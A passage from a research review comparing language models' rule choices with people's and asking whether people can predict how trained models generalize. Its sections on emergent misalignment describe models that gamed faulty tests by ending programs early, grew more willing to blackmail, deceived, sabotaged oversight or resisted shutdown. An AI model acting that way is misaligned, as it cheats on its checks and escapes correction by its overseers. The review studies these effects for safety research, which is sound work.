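The length scale ℓ sets how quickly the correlation between outputs fades as their inputs get farther apart. With ℓ at 8, outputs at inputs 0.1 apart have a correlation of 0.988 under the rough kernel and 0.9994 under the smooth one. The rough kernel produces a jagged curve because it allows small jumps between even very close inputs, which the smooth kernel makes very unlikely.

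Given some input-output pairs, each kernel gives a bell-shaped distribution for the next output. To estimate the language model's inductive biases, Akata and colleagues used the kernel that made its answers most probable.

The method favors rough functions because of the width of these distributions. A kernel for rough functions predicts the next value with less certainty, so its distribution is wider and penalizes answers far from the prediction less. Suppose both kernels predict an output of 0, with a standard deviation of 0.05 for the smooth one and 0.3 for the rough one. If the model answers 0.2, the log-likelihood is about −5.9 under the smooth kernel and 0.1 under the rough one. The rough kernel fits the answer much better, even though both kernels predicted the same output.

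The correction assumes that the model's answers contain extra noise, estimates how much from the data, and adds it to both distributions. If the extra noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, the log-likelihoods in the example become 0.19 for the smooth kernel and −0.05 for the rough one, so the smooth kernel fits slightly better. The correction weakened the Qwen-3 models' apparent bias toward rough functions, but their answers still fit short length scales better than long ones, which suggests a bias toward functions whose outputs change quickly as the input changes.

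The evidence that language models lack the human preference for smoothness is weak, and the test functions are another reason to doubt it. According to the published settings, the random noise added to each output had the same variance as the functions themselves. Much of the variation in the data was therefore noise, which makes a smooth function look rough.

### What training on smooth functions changed

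Akata and colleagues then trained models for 2,000 steps on functions drawn from the smooth kernel. The table shows the average log-likelihood of the models' predictions under that kernel, without the correction. Values closer to zero mean the predictions are more like those of a learner who expects smooth functions.

| Model and test functions | Before training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reward training |
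|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, smooth functions | −6,390 | −3,830 | −3,990 |
| 8 billion parameters, rough functions | −5,030 | −5,980 | −3,780 |
| 14 billion parameters, smooth functions | −3,500 | −3,690 | −3,320 |
| 14 billion parameters, rough functions | −3,310 | −5,750 | −3,220 |

On smooth functions, only the smaller model shifted clearly toward the training data. For the larger model, reward training changed little, and supervised fine-tuning moved the score slightly in the opposite direction, though it improved the score when the researchers used shorter length scales. On rough functions, only the supervised versions got worse. Akata and colleagues suspect that these versions memorized the kind of function they had seen, while the reward-trained versions learned something more general.

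*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) supports the same conclusion with evidence from models' internal features. It compares supervised fine-tuning with reward training, using the same starting model and data. Supervised fine-tuning created many features that the original model lacked, and these stabilized early in training. Reward training kept more of the original features and changed them gradually.

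In the function study, predictions closer to the true value received more reward. A model that expects smoothness predicts smooth functions better, so the reward favored the new preference. Akata and colleagues also left out the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Their result therefore confirms that reward training can replace a preference that receives less reward, but it doesn't show what happens to a preference when two rules get the same reward. Training moved this model toward the human preference because the training functions happened to be the kind people expect.

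The study uses the word "base" misleadingly, to mean the model before the researchers' own training rather than a model trained only to predict text. When they repeated the training with Llama 3.1 8B, they started from the Instruct version, which had already been post-trained. They don't say which version of Qwen-3 they used, so the study can't show whether the developers' post-training created, removed or preserved the starting preference. With Llama, both kinds of training made the predictions more probable under every kernel, including the rough ones, probably because the answers became less erratic.

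### Hidden rules in games

Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025) make the most direct claim that reasoning training harms rule learning, in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*. They gave eight models short records of play from altered versions of chess, poker, blackjack and a dice game, and asked the models to work out the rules. Each game mixed normal rules with special ones. In chess, for example, one piece might move diagonally like a bishop, while another moves any distance in a straight line and then one square diagonally.

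Most models found more than 90% of the normal rules. On the special rules, the four reasoning models did consistently worse than the four non-reasoning models. For one special chess rule, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were right in 55–65% of cases, while the reasoning models they were paired with were right in fewer than 25%.

The pairs are poorly matched, however:

| Without long reasoning | Reasoning model |
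|---|---|
| GPT-4o | o3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1, 32-billion-parameter version |
| Qwen2.5-Max | QwQ-32B |
| Grok-2 | Grok-3-Mini |

Three of the four reasoning models are small and are compared with large models from the same developers. The small R1 also learned its style of reasoning through supervised fine-tuning on the full R1's answers, not through rewards. Only the comparison between GPT-4o and o3 avoids the difference in size, and those two models differ in many other ways. The results therefore can't separate the effect of reward training from the effects of size, training data and writing out reasoning.

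Another problem is that the scoring depends on whether a stated rule matches the intended one, as judged by GPT-4o, itself one of the eight models. In one poker variant, a hand whose values alternate between odd and even beats any straight. A model proposed instead that the suits alternate between red and black, and GPT-4o rejected this. If all the winning hands in the record also alternated in color, the model's rule fit the examples, and its mistake was to choose a different rule from the one the designers intended. The error categories don't separate such cases from rules that the record contradicts. There are also no human results, so a low score doesn't mean that a model was unlike people.

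The kinds of errors are more informative. The most common error in failed answers from R1, QwQ and Grok-3-Mini was using arithmetic where it didn't belong, such as treating card suits as numbers. This accounted for 40–61% of the errors, depending on the game and model. Misplaced arithmetic also appears in reasoning models' errors on other rule-finding tasks, and Claude's rule about the second-smallest color number is similar. Training on mathematics problems with checkable answers might well encourage this error. But Jin and colleagues classified only the reasoning models' errors, so we can't tell whether the other models made it less often.

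They also offer a theory of why long reasoning hurts. Each step adds noise, but it also moves the model's belief part of the way toward the truth if the model asks itself a useful question. They argue that the expected error falls at first and then rises, so there is a best length of reasoning. Their equations don't produce that shape on their own. If every step has the same size, and its quality and noise don't depend on earlier steps, each change in the expected error is a fixed multiple of the one before, so the error either keeps falling or keeps rising. A turning point requires the extra assumption that later steps are worse than earlier ones, which may happen if, for example, the model starts to doubt a correct rule.

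Prompting the models to list the relevant objects, propose rules and check them raised accuracy on several special rules in chess and dice by 20–40%. The prompts included worked examples and set a limit of 1,000 tokens. The weights didn't change, so at least part of the weakness came from how the models reasoned rather than what they could infer.

Later results don't support a general disadvantage for reasoning models. In the hidden-category word game, reasoning models took the top two places, though some smaller ones did badly. Success also depended heavily on the rule. Bertolazzi and colleagues report that GPT-5.2-Chat solved every game whose hidden category was "animal", while most models solved far fewer games when it was "artifact". The best reasoning models also now solve nearly all ARC puzzles. The 2025 result probably reflects those particular models and games more than reasoning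 training, but none of the later studies uses matched pairs either.

### The same examples in a prompt or in training

Most of these studies measure the bias a model shows when it learns from examples in a prompt. The same model can show a different bias when it is fine-tuned on the same examples.

*Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Confavreux, Singh and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a task in which each example is a pair of whole numbers below 100 with one of two meaningless labels, "Baz" or "Rud". When the pairs are plotted on a grid, a straight line separates the two labels. Many different lines fit the first few examples, so a learner's answers for other pairs reveal its bias. The researchers gave Llama 3 8B the same examples in the same order, either in a prompt or through supervised fine-tuning, then looked at its answers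 for all 10,000 possible pairs.

The model was about equally accurate whether it learned from examples in the prompt or from fine-tuning, but it generalized differently. With examples in the prompt, it tended to reuse a label for any pair that shared a number with an example. If 30 and 72 was a Baz, it favored Baz for 30 and 15. It also favored the rule "which number is larger?", which corresponds to a line at 45 degrees. When the true line was at 30 degrees, its answers fit a steeper line, and when the true line was at 60 degrees, a shallower one. The fine-tuned model had a much weaker bias toward the diagonal, though it also did best when the line was horizontal, vertical or diagonal. Qwen and Gemma models showed similar patterns.

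The order of the examples mattered in the prompt as well. When the labels strictly alternated, the model ignored the numbers and gave every new pair the label that came next in the alternation. A person might notice the alternation too, but nobody gave people this task, so this result can't show which version is more humanlike.

These results seem to conflict with those of Ghosh and colleagues, who found that prompt learning and fine-tuning were most alike when examples were few. But they measured likeness by correlating how difficult each string was for the two versions. That correlation stayed below 0.8, so the two versions could still have learned different rules. Confavreux and colleagues mapped the label each version gave for every case, which is better evidence of the rule a model will follow.

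Ghosh and colleagues also found that replacing familiar symbols with ones the models had rarely seen during training, while keeping the grammar the same, hurt prompt learning much more than fine-tuning. A preference measured in a prompt with digits may therefore not hold when the same rule is written in other symbols. On languages with slightly different grammars, prompt learning and fine-tuning did about equally well.

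Lampinen and colleagues found that language models were better at drawing conclusions from facts given in the prompt than from facts learned through fine-tuning alone. For example, if all troffs are glons and all glons are yomps, then all troffs are yomps. Fine-tuning alone gave some correct conclusions, perhaps because a few of them follow familiar patterns of words. The advantage of prompts nearly disappeared for categories with only one fact in the training text. The researchers used an instruction-tuned model for the prompt tests, so the results don't show whether a base model would have the same advantage.

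All three studies compare prompting with supervised fine-tuning. None of them also trains a third copy of the model with rewards on the same ambiguous examples. Akata and colleagues did train with rewards, but they then tested the trained model by prompting it.

### The comparison nobody has made

Each study covers only part of the question. Psych-201 compares matched base and post-trained models with people, but rarely on rule choice. The function study measures an inductive bias before and after reward training, but the starting models had probably already been post-trained, and its tasks have no human answers for comparison. The game study tests rule learning, but without matched models. The comparison of two Llama 2 versions on logical rules comes close, but the two versions didn't get the same feedback.

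We lack a test that follows one model through every stage of its training, using examples that fit several rules, and asks people the same questions. Suitable materials have existed since *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (2022) introduced a set of tasks in which each example fits more than one rule. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) gave GPT-3 labeled texts in which, for instance, every positive text was about one topic and every negative text about another. GPT-3 strongly tended to sort new texts by sentiment. An instruction-tuned model kept sorting by sentiment even when the prompt gave instructions and examples in favor of punctuation. This study makes the right kind of measurement but doesn't follow one model from stage to stage.

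Suitable models also now exist. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), which studies how similar models' answers are, used public versions of Olmo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B from each stage of post-training, along with their base models. The base models gave unstable answers to direct questions, so the researchers first showed them three worked examples. They did this once with lists and bold type in the examples and once without, in case a model copied the layout as well as the content. A study of rule choice would need even more care, because worked examples can themselves suggest which kind of rule to prefer.

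## Can people foresee how a trained model will generalize?

A model that follows an unintended rule is less dangerous if people can predict the failure. Researchers have tested three kinds of forecast, each in a different way. A user who has seen a few of a model's answers predicts which other questions it will get right. An auditor tries to work out which rule a finished model has learned. A developer predicts how new training will change a model before starting it. Someone could be good at one of these forecasts and poor at the others.

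### Which questions will a model get right?

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people form beliefs about a model's answer to one question after seeing its answer to another. They call this the human generalization function.

In their online survey, participants first estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered another question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks, ranging from law and chemistry to logic puzzles. For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimates. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small and older language model, to pick pairs that were likely to change them, and ended up with 18,972 responses.

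People revised their beliefs in fairly predictable ways. Given one new pair that changed people's beliefs and one that didn't, BERT could tell which was which about 81% of the time, compared with 60% for predictions based only on whether the model's first answer was right. According to BERT's predictions, a wrong answer changes people's beliefs more often than a right one (46% against 32%). The effect also depends on the question's difficulty. People learn little about how a model will do in chemistry from seeing it answer an easy question about colors correctly, but they expect less of it if it gets that question wrong.

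This way of reasoning works for human experts but can fail for language models. Llama 2 70B correctly calculated an economic quantity, which made people more confident that it could do a sum with small whole numbers, but it got the sum wrong. In another case, it correctly tracked which soccer players had swapped positions, then failed on an almost identical problem.

Vafa and colleagues point out that a more capable model can give worse results if users misjudge what it can do. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and its user notices this and asks it nothing else. A second model can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Its user concludes that it can do all mathematics and asks it equal numbers of arithmetic, single-variable and multivariable questions. The first model answers every question correctly, and the second answers two-thirds correctly.

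To see whether this happens with real models, they scored people's beliefs against the models' actual answers. If a person gives a model a probability b of being right, the score is b when the model is right and α(1 − b) when it is wrong. They then divided the total by the highest possible total. A larger α means that mistakes do more harm, so a sensible user would rely on the model only when their confidence in it is above α/(1 + α).

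| Model | 50% threshold | 90% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scores best when right and wrong answers count equally and worst when mistakes are penalized heavily. Vafa and colleagues conclude that more capable models can do worse on the questions people choose for them, because people become overconfident in them.

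The last column is weaker evidence than that suggests. At a 99% threshold, a wrong answer counts 99 times as much as a right one, so the score is roughly people's average doubt about the questions the model got wrong. The scores of 0.379 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for Alpaca mean that people gave each model a little over a 60% chance of being right on questions it got wrong, so they were about equally bad at anticipating either model's errors. The gap is small enough to be chance, since the scores come from 500 sampled pairs and use BERT's estimates of people's beliefs. The score is also divided by the highest possible total, so GPT-4 gets almost no credit for making fewer mistakes.

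*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou et al., *Nature*, 2024) found that models broadly made fewer errors on questions that people considered easy. But the newer models made some mistakes even on the easiest questions. They also tended to give a plausible wrong answer where earlier models had avoided the question, and people checking the answers often missed these errors.

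Comparable studies of 2025 and 2026 models are scarce, and the closest evidence is indirect. In *PotARCin*, models that solved an ARC puzzle often failed at least one other task based on the same rule. Someone who saw a model produce the right grid might well expect it to recognize another grid that follows the same rule, but the study did not ask people what they expected.

### When narrow training has broad effects

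Much of the work on predicting the effects of training grew out of a finding called emergent misalignment. Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code, and the model then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) mentions replies that told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, and called for the end of humanity.

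*Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts that two controls didn't have this effect. One was training on secure code, and the other was training on insecure code that the prompts presented as educational material. One possible explanation is that the original answers fit two rules, "write insecure code" and "act against the user's interests", and the second no longer fits when the user has asked for insecure code in order to learn from it.

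In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI reproduced the effect with other kinds of bad answers, training GPT-4o on wrong advice in areas such as health, law and car maintenance. Each set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, while correct answers to the same questions didn't. Subtle errors had a slightly stronger effect than absurd ones, which makes the problem harder to catch by reading the data.

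How often such models misbehave varies widely. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause misalignment. On the eight questions used in most earlier studies, models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 0% of the time on average. On a longer test with 3,202 items, discriminatory answers were still more common than before fine-tuning.

They also measured how far each model moved toward the worst possible result. A model that misbehaves on 20% of prompts before training and 60% after has covered half the remaining distance, so it scores 0.5. Averaged over all datasets, scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to size. Nearly all the datasets had a harmless version with the same prompts, and training on those versions had almost no effect. However, part of Ministral's score may reflect a loss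 of ability. Qwen's unusual design may also have limited what fine-tuning could change, because the method adjusted the attention components in only 16 of its 64 layers.

Whether training makes a model more or less safe can depend on the starting point. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports that the same training on insecure code made some intermediate versions of a base model more misaligned and others slightly safer. Minor properties of the data also matter. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a difference in answer length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to fix a misaligned model almost at once.

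Models can also give misaligned answers after training on data that isn't harmful. *Position* (2026), a critique of research in this area, reports misaligned answers 5.9% of the time from models trained to express unpopular artistic tastes and 4.5% of the time from models trained to express a fondness for toilet humor. Another team had found a similar rate, 4.0%, after training on misaligned code. Predicting misalignment from how harmful a dataset looks would therefore produce both false alarms and misses.

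In later work from Betley's group, a model trained on outdated bird names behaved as if it were living in the nineteenth century. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which a misaligned model generated sequences of numbers. The researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, and trained another model on the rest. That model could still become misaligned, although a person reading the remaining numbers would have no basis for predicting this.

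Such surprises have also occurred in commercial products. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic report that a dataset meant to teach Claude Opus 4.7 business skills had made it more dishonest. Anthropic discovered this only after release.

### Similar effects from reward training

In the experiments above, the model learned to copy bad answers, which carry a lot of information about the kind of character who would write them. A reward is only a number, but Wang and colleagues still got broad misalignment by rewarding o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for wrong advice or insecure code. The effect was stronger in a version without safety training, a difference they didn't see with supervised fine-tuning.

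Reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task, is a more realistic risk than rewarding wrong advice, which few developers would do on purpose. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 programming problems with faulty tests that an honest solution would fail. The model could pass by cheating, for instance by ending the program before the tests ran, and its instructions hinted at how to do so. As it learned to cheat, it also became more willing to blackmail people and to frame a colleague in unrelated scenarios. Runs in which the model never learned to cheat showed no such increase.

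Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this case prevented most of the spread, even though the model cheated just as much. As in the educational control for insecure code, the behavior stayed the same but its apparent meaning changed, and the model generalized differently. Anthropic researchers had earlier reported the same pattern, but another team tried to replicate it and found no measurable benefit from such instructions.

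Reward hacking doesn't always have such broad effects. When Wang and colleagues studied it on real coding tasks, the model became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned. So knowing that a model will learn to cheat isn't enough to predict how it will generalize.

### Working out which rule a model has learned

After training, what people know about other models may be a better guide to a model's behavior than the model's descriptions of itself. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' general descriptions of themselves with their behavior on nine tests, covering topics including sycophancy and reward hacking. The average correlation was 0.04, so the descriptions were almost useless for prediction. Assuming that a model would behave like the average of other models gave a correlation of 0.53.

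In a more elaborate example, Jose and Stastny trained a model on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find faults in software. When questioned, the model seemed to have learned this. It spoke well of reward hacking, defended it in debate, and approved of its own cheating when shown examples. If it had learned that cheating is harmless, learning to cheat shouldn't have made it misaligned. Instead, it became more misaligned than a model that had never seen the documents, with misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across its training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other model.

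The same method did predict what happened when the researchers taught the model a new association between reward hacking and certain ethical views, but it failed when the documents had to replace an existing association. In both cases the model gave the expected answers when questioned, so an auditor who relied on those answers couldn't have told the two cases apart.

Researchers can also look inside the model. Wang and colleagues identified a pattern of activity they associate with a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made GPT-4o misbehave, and suppressing it made misaligned versions behave better. The pattern was active in all the misaligned models they examined and sometimes appeared before the researchers' ordinary tests detected a problem. On this account, the model has learned something like "play a bad character", which is simpler than a separate rule for each kind of harm.

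In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) doubt that one such rule explains every case. They extracted a "misalignment direction" from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a copy of the same model trained instead on bad medical advice. The second model became more misaligned. The directions from medical and financial advice were very similar to each other but almost unrelated to the one from code.

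A trained model may also follow no stable rule. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, wrote 175 questions where ambiguity or indifference could not easily explain contradictory answers. Models fine-tuned on narrow data still contradicted themselves when asked the same question again, including questions about their own identity. A forecaster could at best estimate how often such a model will give each kind of answer.

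### Researchers try to predict side effects

The most direct evidence on people's foresight comes from Ye and colleagues, who built an automated search for training data that looks ordinary but changes a model's behavior in a way readers wouldn't expect. The search produced 6,575 small datasets, each making a model more likely to do one of eight things, such as resist being shut down, encourage drunk driving, or talk as if it lived in the nineteenth century. One dataset consists of answers to everyday questions, yet a model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated, distressed apologies.

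Twenty-five machine-learning researchers then took part in a test with 64 of these datasets. Each researcher read nine datasets and guessed which of the eight behaviors each dataset would produce. One of the nine was an easy attention check, which four people failed, leaving 21 people and 168 guesses.

The researchers were right 63% of the time. Random guessing would have been right 50% of the time, because most datasets produced several of the behaviors and any of them counted as correct. With 168 guesses, the margin of error is about seven percentage points, so they probably did better than chance, but not by much. They typically spent 2.6 minutes on each dataset, and a developer with more at stake might look longer.

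GPT-5.6 Sol was right 86% of the time on the same datasets. When it didn't name the behavior that the search had aimed for, it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which 67% of the datasets happened to produce. A forecaster who always gave that answer would therefore have done slightly better than the human experts. If only the intended behavior counts as correct, GPT-5.6 Sol still did better than people, scoring 57% to their 21%, compared with 12.5% for random guessing.

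The results don't show how predictable ordinary training data is, because the search had favored datasets whose effects language models failed to predict. Those datasets were also hard for people, who scored 24 points above chance where all three model auditors had guessed the effect correctly, but only 5 points above chance where none had. The format, however, made the test easier than a developer's task. Participants knew that every dataset had a side effect and chose from a list of eight, while a developer has no list and doesn't know whether there is anything to find.

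### Can models predict what training will do?

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sets a task closer to the one developers face. The forecaster reads about a model, a dataset and one kind of bad behavior, then estimates the probability that training will noticeably increase that behavior. The benchmark has more than 5,000 such questions, and the test used models and datasets that were not in the examples available for building forecasters. About 22% of the test cases showed an increase, so always answering "no" would be right about 78% of the time.

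For this reason, the researchers mainly checked whether a forecaster gave higher probabilities to the cases where behavior got worse. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that the forecaster ranks a randomly chosen bad case above a randomly chosen harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The model about to be trained, predicting its own behavior | 0.448 |
| Leading models, asked directly | 0.48–0.65 |
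| An open model fine-tuned on past outcomes | 0.682 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given four measurements | 0.785 |
| A simple statistical formula using the same four measurements | 0.801 |

The most important measurement was how broadly the data pushes a model toward misbehavior of any kind, as judged by a language model that searched the dataset. The others were how strongly the data encourages the specific behavior, how often that behavior had increased in other training runs, and how often the model already showed it. Language models could apparently read the data well enough, but were poor at estimating probabilities from it without help.

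GPT-5.6 Sol did well in Ye and colleagues' test, but it was right only 49% of the time when Chen and colleagues asked it directly about a set with equal numbers of bad and harmless cases. The difference in questions may explain much of this gap. In Ye and colleagues' test, the model knew that something would change and had to say what, whereas Chen and colleagues asked it whether a particular behavior would change at all. Developers usually face the second question, which Chen and colleagues didn't ask people to answer.

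Simple comparisons can predict generalization better than a model's judgment can. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) trained three models to show one trait at a time, such as cooperation or risk-taking, and measured the effect on 23 other traits. They compared several ways of predicting those side effects. The table gives the correlation between each method's predictions and the measured effects of supervised fine-tuning.

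| Basis for the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same training on other models | 0.71 |
| Telling the model in its instructions to show the trait | 0.58 |
| The average side effect of training the same model on other traits | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5's best forecasts | 0.35 |
| Training on neutral examples that target no trait | 0.34 |
| How the traits go together in people | 0.32 |
| The model's prediction about itself | 0.24 |

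The predictor in the third row doesn't use the trait that the training targeted, yet it does much better than Claude. Of all the rows, this one counts most against trying to predict side effects by thinking about the trait. Much of the change was general drift. In one Qwen model, that drift was back toward the base version, as if almost any further training undid some of its post-training.

The row about people is a rough test of whether humanlike intuitions carry over, although Claude supplied the human correlations from its own knowledge. These correlations helped somewhat with prediction. But training for cooperation made the models less agreeable and more willing to comply with harmful requests, although cooperative people tend to be agreeable and considerate. Training a model to claim that it is sentient strengthened its tendency toward self-preservation more than any other harmless-looking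 training did.

Li and colleagues had more success with the narrower question of which prompts will bring out bad behavior once a model has become misaligned. Before training, they measured how close each of 822 prompts was to the training data in the model's internal activity. Closer prompts drew worse answers after training, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and bad behavior. This figure somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, because they averaged the answers in groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer of the network that gave the best result. Developers also can't use the method to predict whether a dataset will cause misalignment in the first place, which depended heavily on format. Rewriting advice as computer code, with the same content, cut misalignment by about half.

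Forecasting a single number is hard for models too. In one set of tests in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 predicted how the best score in a run would develop. Across all kinds of runs combined, neither did better than assuming the score would not change. Replacing a run's settings with those of a run on a different task made no measurable difference to their accuracy, so the correct settings don't seem to have helped them.

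Most of these forecasts concern supervised fine-tuning, which may be a poor guide to reward training. When Hunter and colleagues used both methods to teach the same traits, the side effects of the two methods had a correlation of only 0.42. The side effects of reward training on one model were easier to predict from reward training on the other models, with a correlation of 0.63. To predict how rewards will affect a new model, a developer would therefore do better to try the same rewards on another model than to rely on the effects of supervised fine-tuning on the new model.

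## Does distance from human biases predict the failures people miss?

Before releasing a model, a developer could measure how far its rule choices are from people's. That would be a useful warning if the distance also showed where the model's failures will surprise people. The argument for expecting this has three steps:

1. People forecast a learner's behavior by asking what they would infer from the same examples.
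2. The model prefers different rules.
3. Its unforeseen failures should therefore be most common where the two preferences differ most.

Models clearly prefer different rules from people on some tasks, as o1-mini did in the number game and o3 did on ConceptARC. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) gives an example from language, where people, clearly unlike language models, extended patterns in an essentially all-or-nothing way. There is less evidence on how people make forecasts, and almost none on whether unforeseen failures occur where the preferences differ.

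### How the argument can become circular

If "unexpected" only means "unlike what people would infer", every departure from human rule choice is unexpected by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise. Researchers therefore have to ask people to predict the model's choices. They should not ask the same people who chose the rules, because someone who has just picked "even numbers" may repeat that answer when asked about the model.

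The word "failure" can cause the same problem. If a designer writes examples to illustrate the rule that seems most natural to them, a model with unhumanlike preferences will fail more often simply because the designer is human. This is a real advantage of humanlike models, since most designers are people. But failing less often doesn't show that people can predict the failures that remain. A fair test needs a standard of failure that doesn't depend on what people find natural, such as a hidden rule that a program draws at random.

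### Do people expect a model to choose as they would?

Psychologists call it projection when people assume that others share their tastes or beliefs. He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, tested whether people project onto GPT-4o. They asked 300 Americans to make nine economic decisions and then predict what the model would choose for a human user, with a bonus for accurate predictions. The table shows the averages for four of the decisions.

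| Decision | People's choice | People's forecast for GPT-4o | GPT-4o's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens given to a stranger, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Tokens bet, out of 100, with a 35% chance of tripling them | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Cooperating in a single Prisoner's Dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |
| Guessing two-thirds of the average guess, from 0 to 100 | 51 | 49 | 24 |

He and colleagues summarized each row by dividing the forecast's distance from the human average by the sum of its distances from the human average and from the model's choice. The result is 0 if people forecast their own average and 1 if they forecast the model perfectly. It was 0.20 for giving to a stranger and ranged from 0.08 to 0.20 across the nine decisions.

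Individuals also projected their own tastes onto GPT-4o. Someone who gave 10 tokens more than average predicted that it would give about 3.5 tokens more than other people predicted. Generous people also forecast more generosity in a problem they hadn't faced, so they weren't just repeating a remembered answer. Another 300 people, asked to forecast other participants' choices, projected about as strongly but were much more accurate. Projection works reasonably well for predicting people but fails here because GPT-4o chooses differently.

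The argument depends on this kind of result, but the decisions were about taste and strategy rather than which rule fits some examples. The task also encouraged people to project their own preferences onto the model, because it was choosing for a human user and they could reasonably expect it to choose as a user would.

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) come closer to measuring forecasts of failure in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*. They showed 41 people 89 photographs and asked which of two labels an image classifier had given each one. The classifier was right on only 30, but participants expected it to be right 73% of the time. Even if participants foresaw all 30 correct answers, they must have expected a correct answer on at least 59% of the photographs it got wrong.

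Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that people project, because people find such photographs easy. But participants who simply believed that computers are good at recognizing images might have expected the same. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people do hold general beliefs like this. They overestimate how well AI systems perform relative to themselves, and they expect a system that is good at one thing to be good at others, even after seeing evidence against it. A forecaster who thinks computers are good at arithmetic might be less surprised than the argument predicts when a model treats colors as numbers.

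Forecasters could also learn a model's habits. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred models' beliefs from some of their answers and used those beliefs to predict the models' decisions in new kinds of situations. For the most capable models, the predictions explained roughly 60–80% of the variation. This shows that a model can be predictable without being humanlike, but the forecaster was a statistical method, so the result doesn't show that users could do the same.

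### Humanlike rules can fail and unhumanlike rules can work

A learner's rule can be humanlike or not, and it can work or fail on new cases.

| | Works on new cases | Fails on new cases |
|---|---|---|
| Humanlike rule | "Powers of two" after 16, 8, 2 and 64, if that is the hidden rule | "Rising by two" after 2, 4, 6, if the hidden rule is "any increasing numbers" |
| Unhumanlike rule | Claude's second-smallest color number, on the test grid it saw | The same rule, if the colors come in a different order |

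To test the argument, researchers have to count all four combinations and record how often people foresaw the failures. Collections of misgeneralization cases can't supply these counts because they contain only failures.

It can also be hard to tell whether a rule is humanlike. The agent that Langosco and colleagues trained on the video game CoinRun kept running right even when the coin was elsewhere. That seems unhumanlike because people know what coins are for, but people who have played such games know that the usual aim is to run right until the level ends. The researchers didn't ask anyone to infer the rule from the training levels.

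The usual success score can also hide this kind of failure. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way still got the moved coin in 59% of levels. A program that moved and jumped to the right at random got it in 55.5%, because the coin was often in its way. To detect an unintended rule, researchers need to know how well that rule would score by itself.

Some tasks need more varied training than others to prevent the failure. Shah and colleagues found that placing the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, and it kept heading for the corner unless the cheese could appear in quite a large area during training.

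A third agent had to collect keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. Keys were scarce in training. When keys became plentiful, the agent often collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were useless. A human player might well hoard keys too. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn unintended goals that are simple for the network or that come up more often than the reward does. Neither property depends on what people would infer, so failures could be most common where an unintended rule is easy to learn, whether or not people would favor that rule too.

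Emergent misalignment may be a humanlike inference that people still failed to foresee. If a programmer kept secretly putting security holes into customers' software, most people would think badly of the programmer and distrust their advice on other subjects. They wouldn't if the customers had asked for insecure code to use in a class, and models trained on that version didn't become misaligned either. Yet machine-learning researchers did only slightly better than chance at predicting side effects of this general kind.

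People may have missed the broader effect because they thought of fine-tuning as teaching a skill, and so expected a model that writes bad code but is otherwise unchanged. They might have expected the effect if they had asked what kind of person would write these answers. To test this, researchers could show people the training examples and ask how the person who wrote them would answer unrelated questions. If most people predicted harmful answers, a measure of distance from human inference would miss this serious failure.

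### Mistakes that people share

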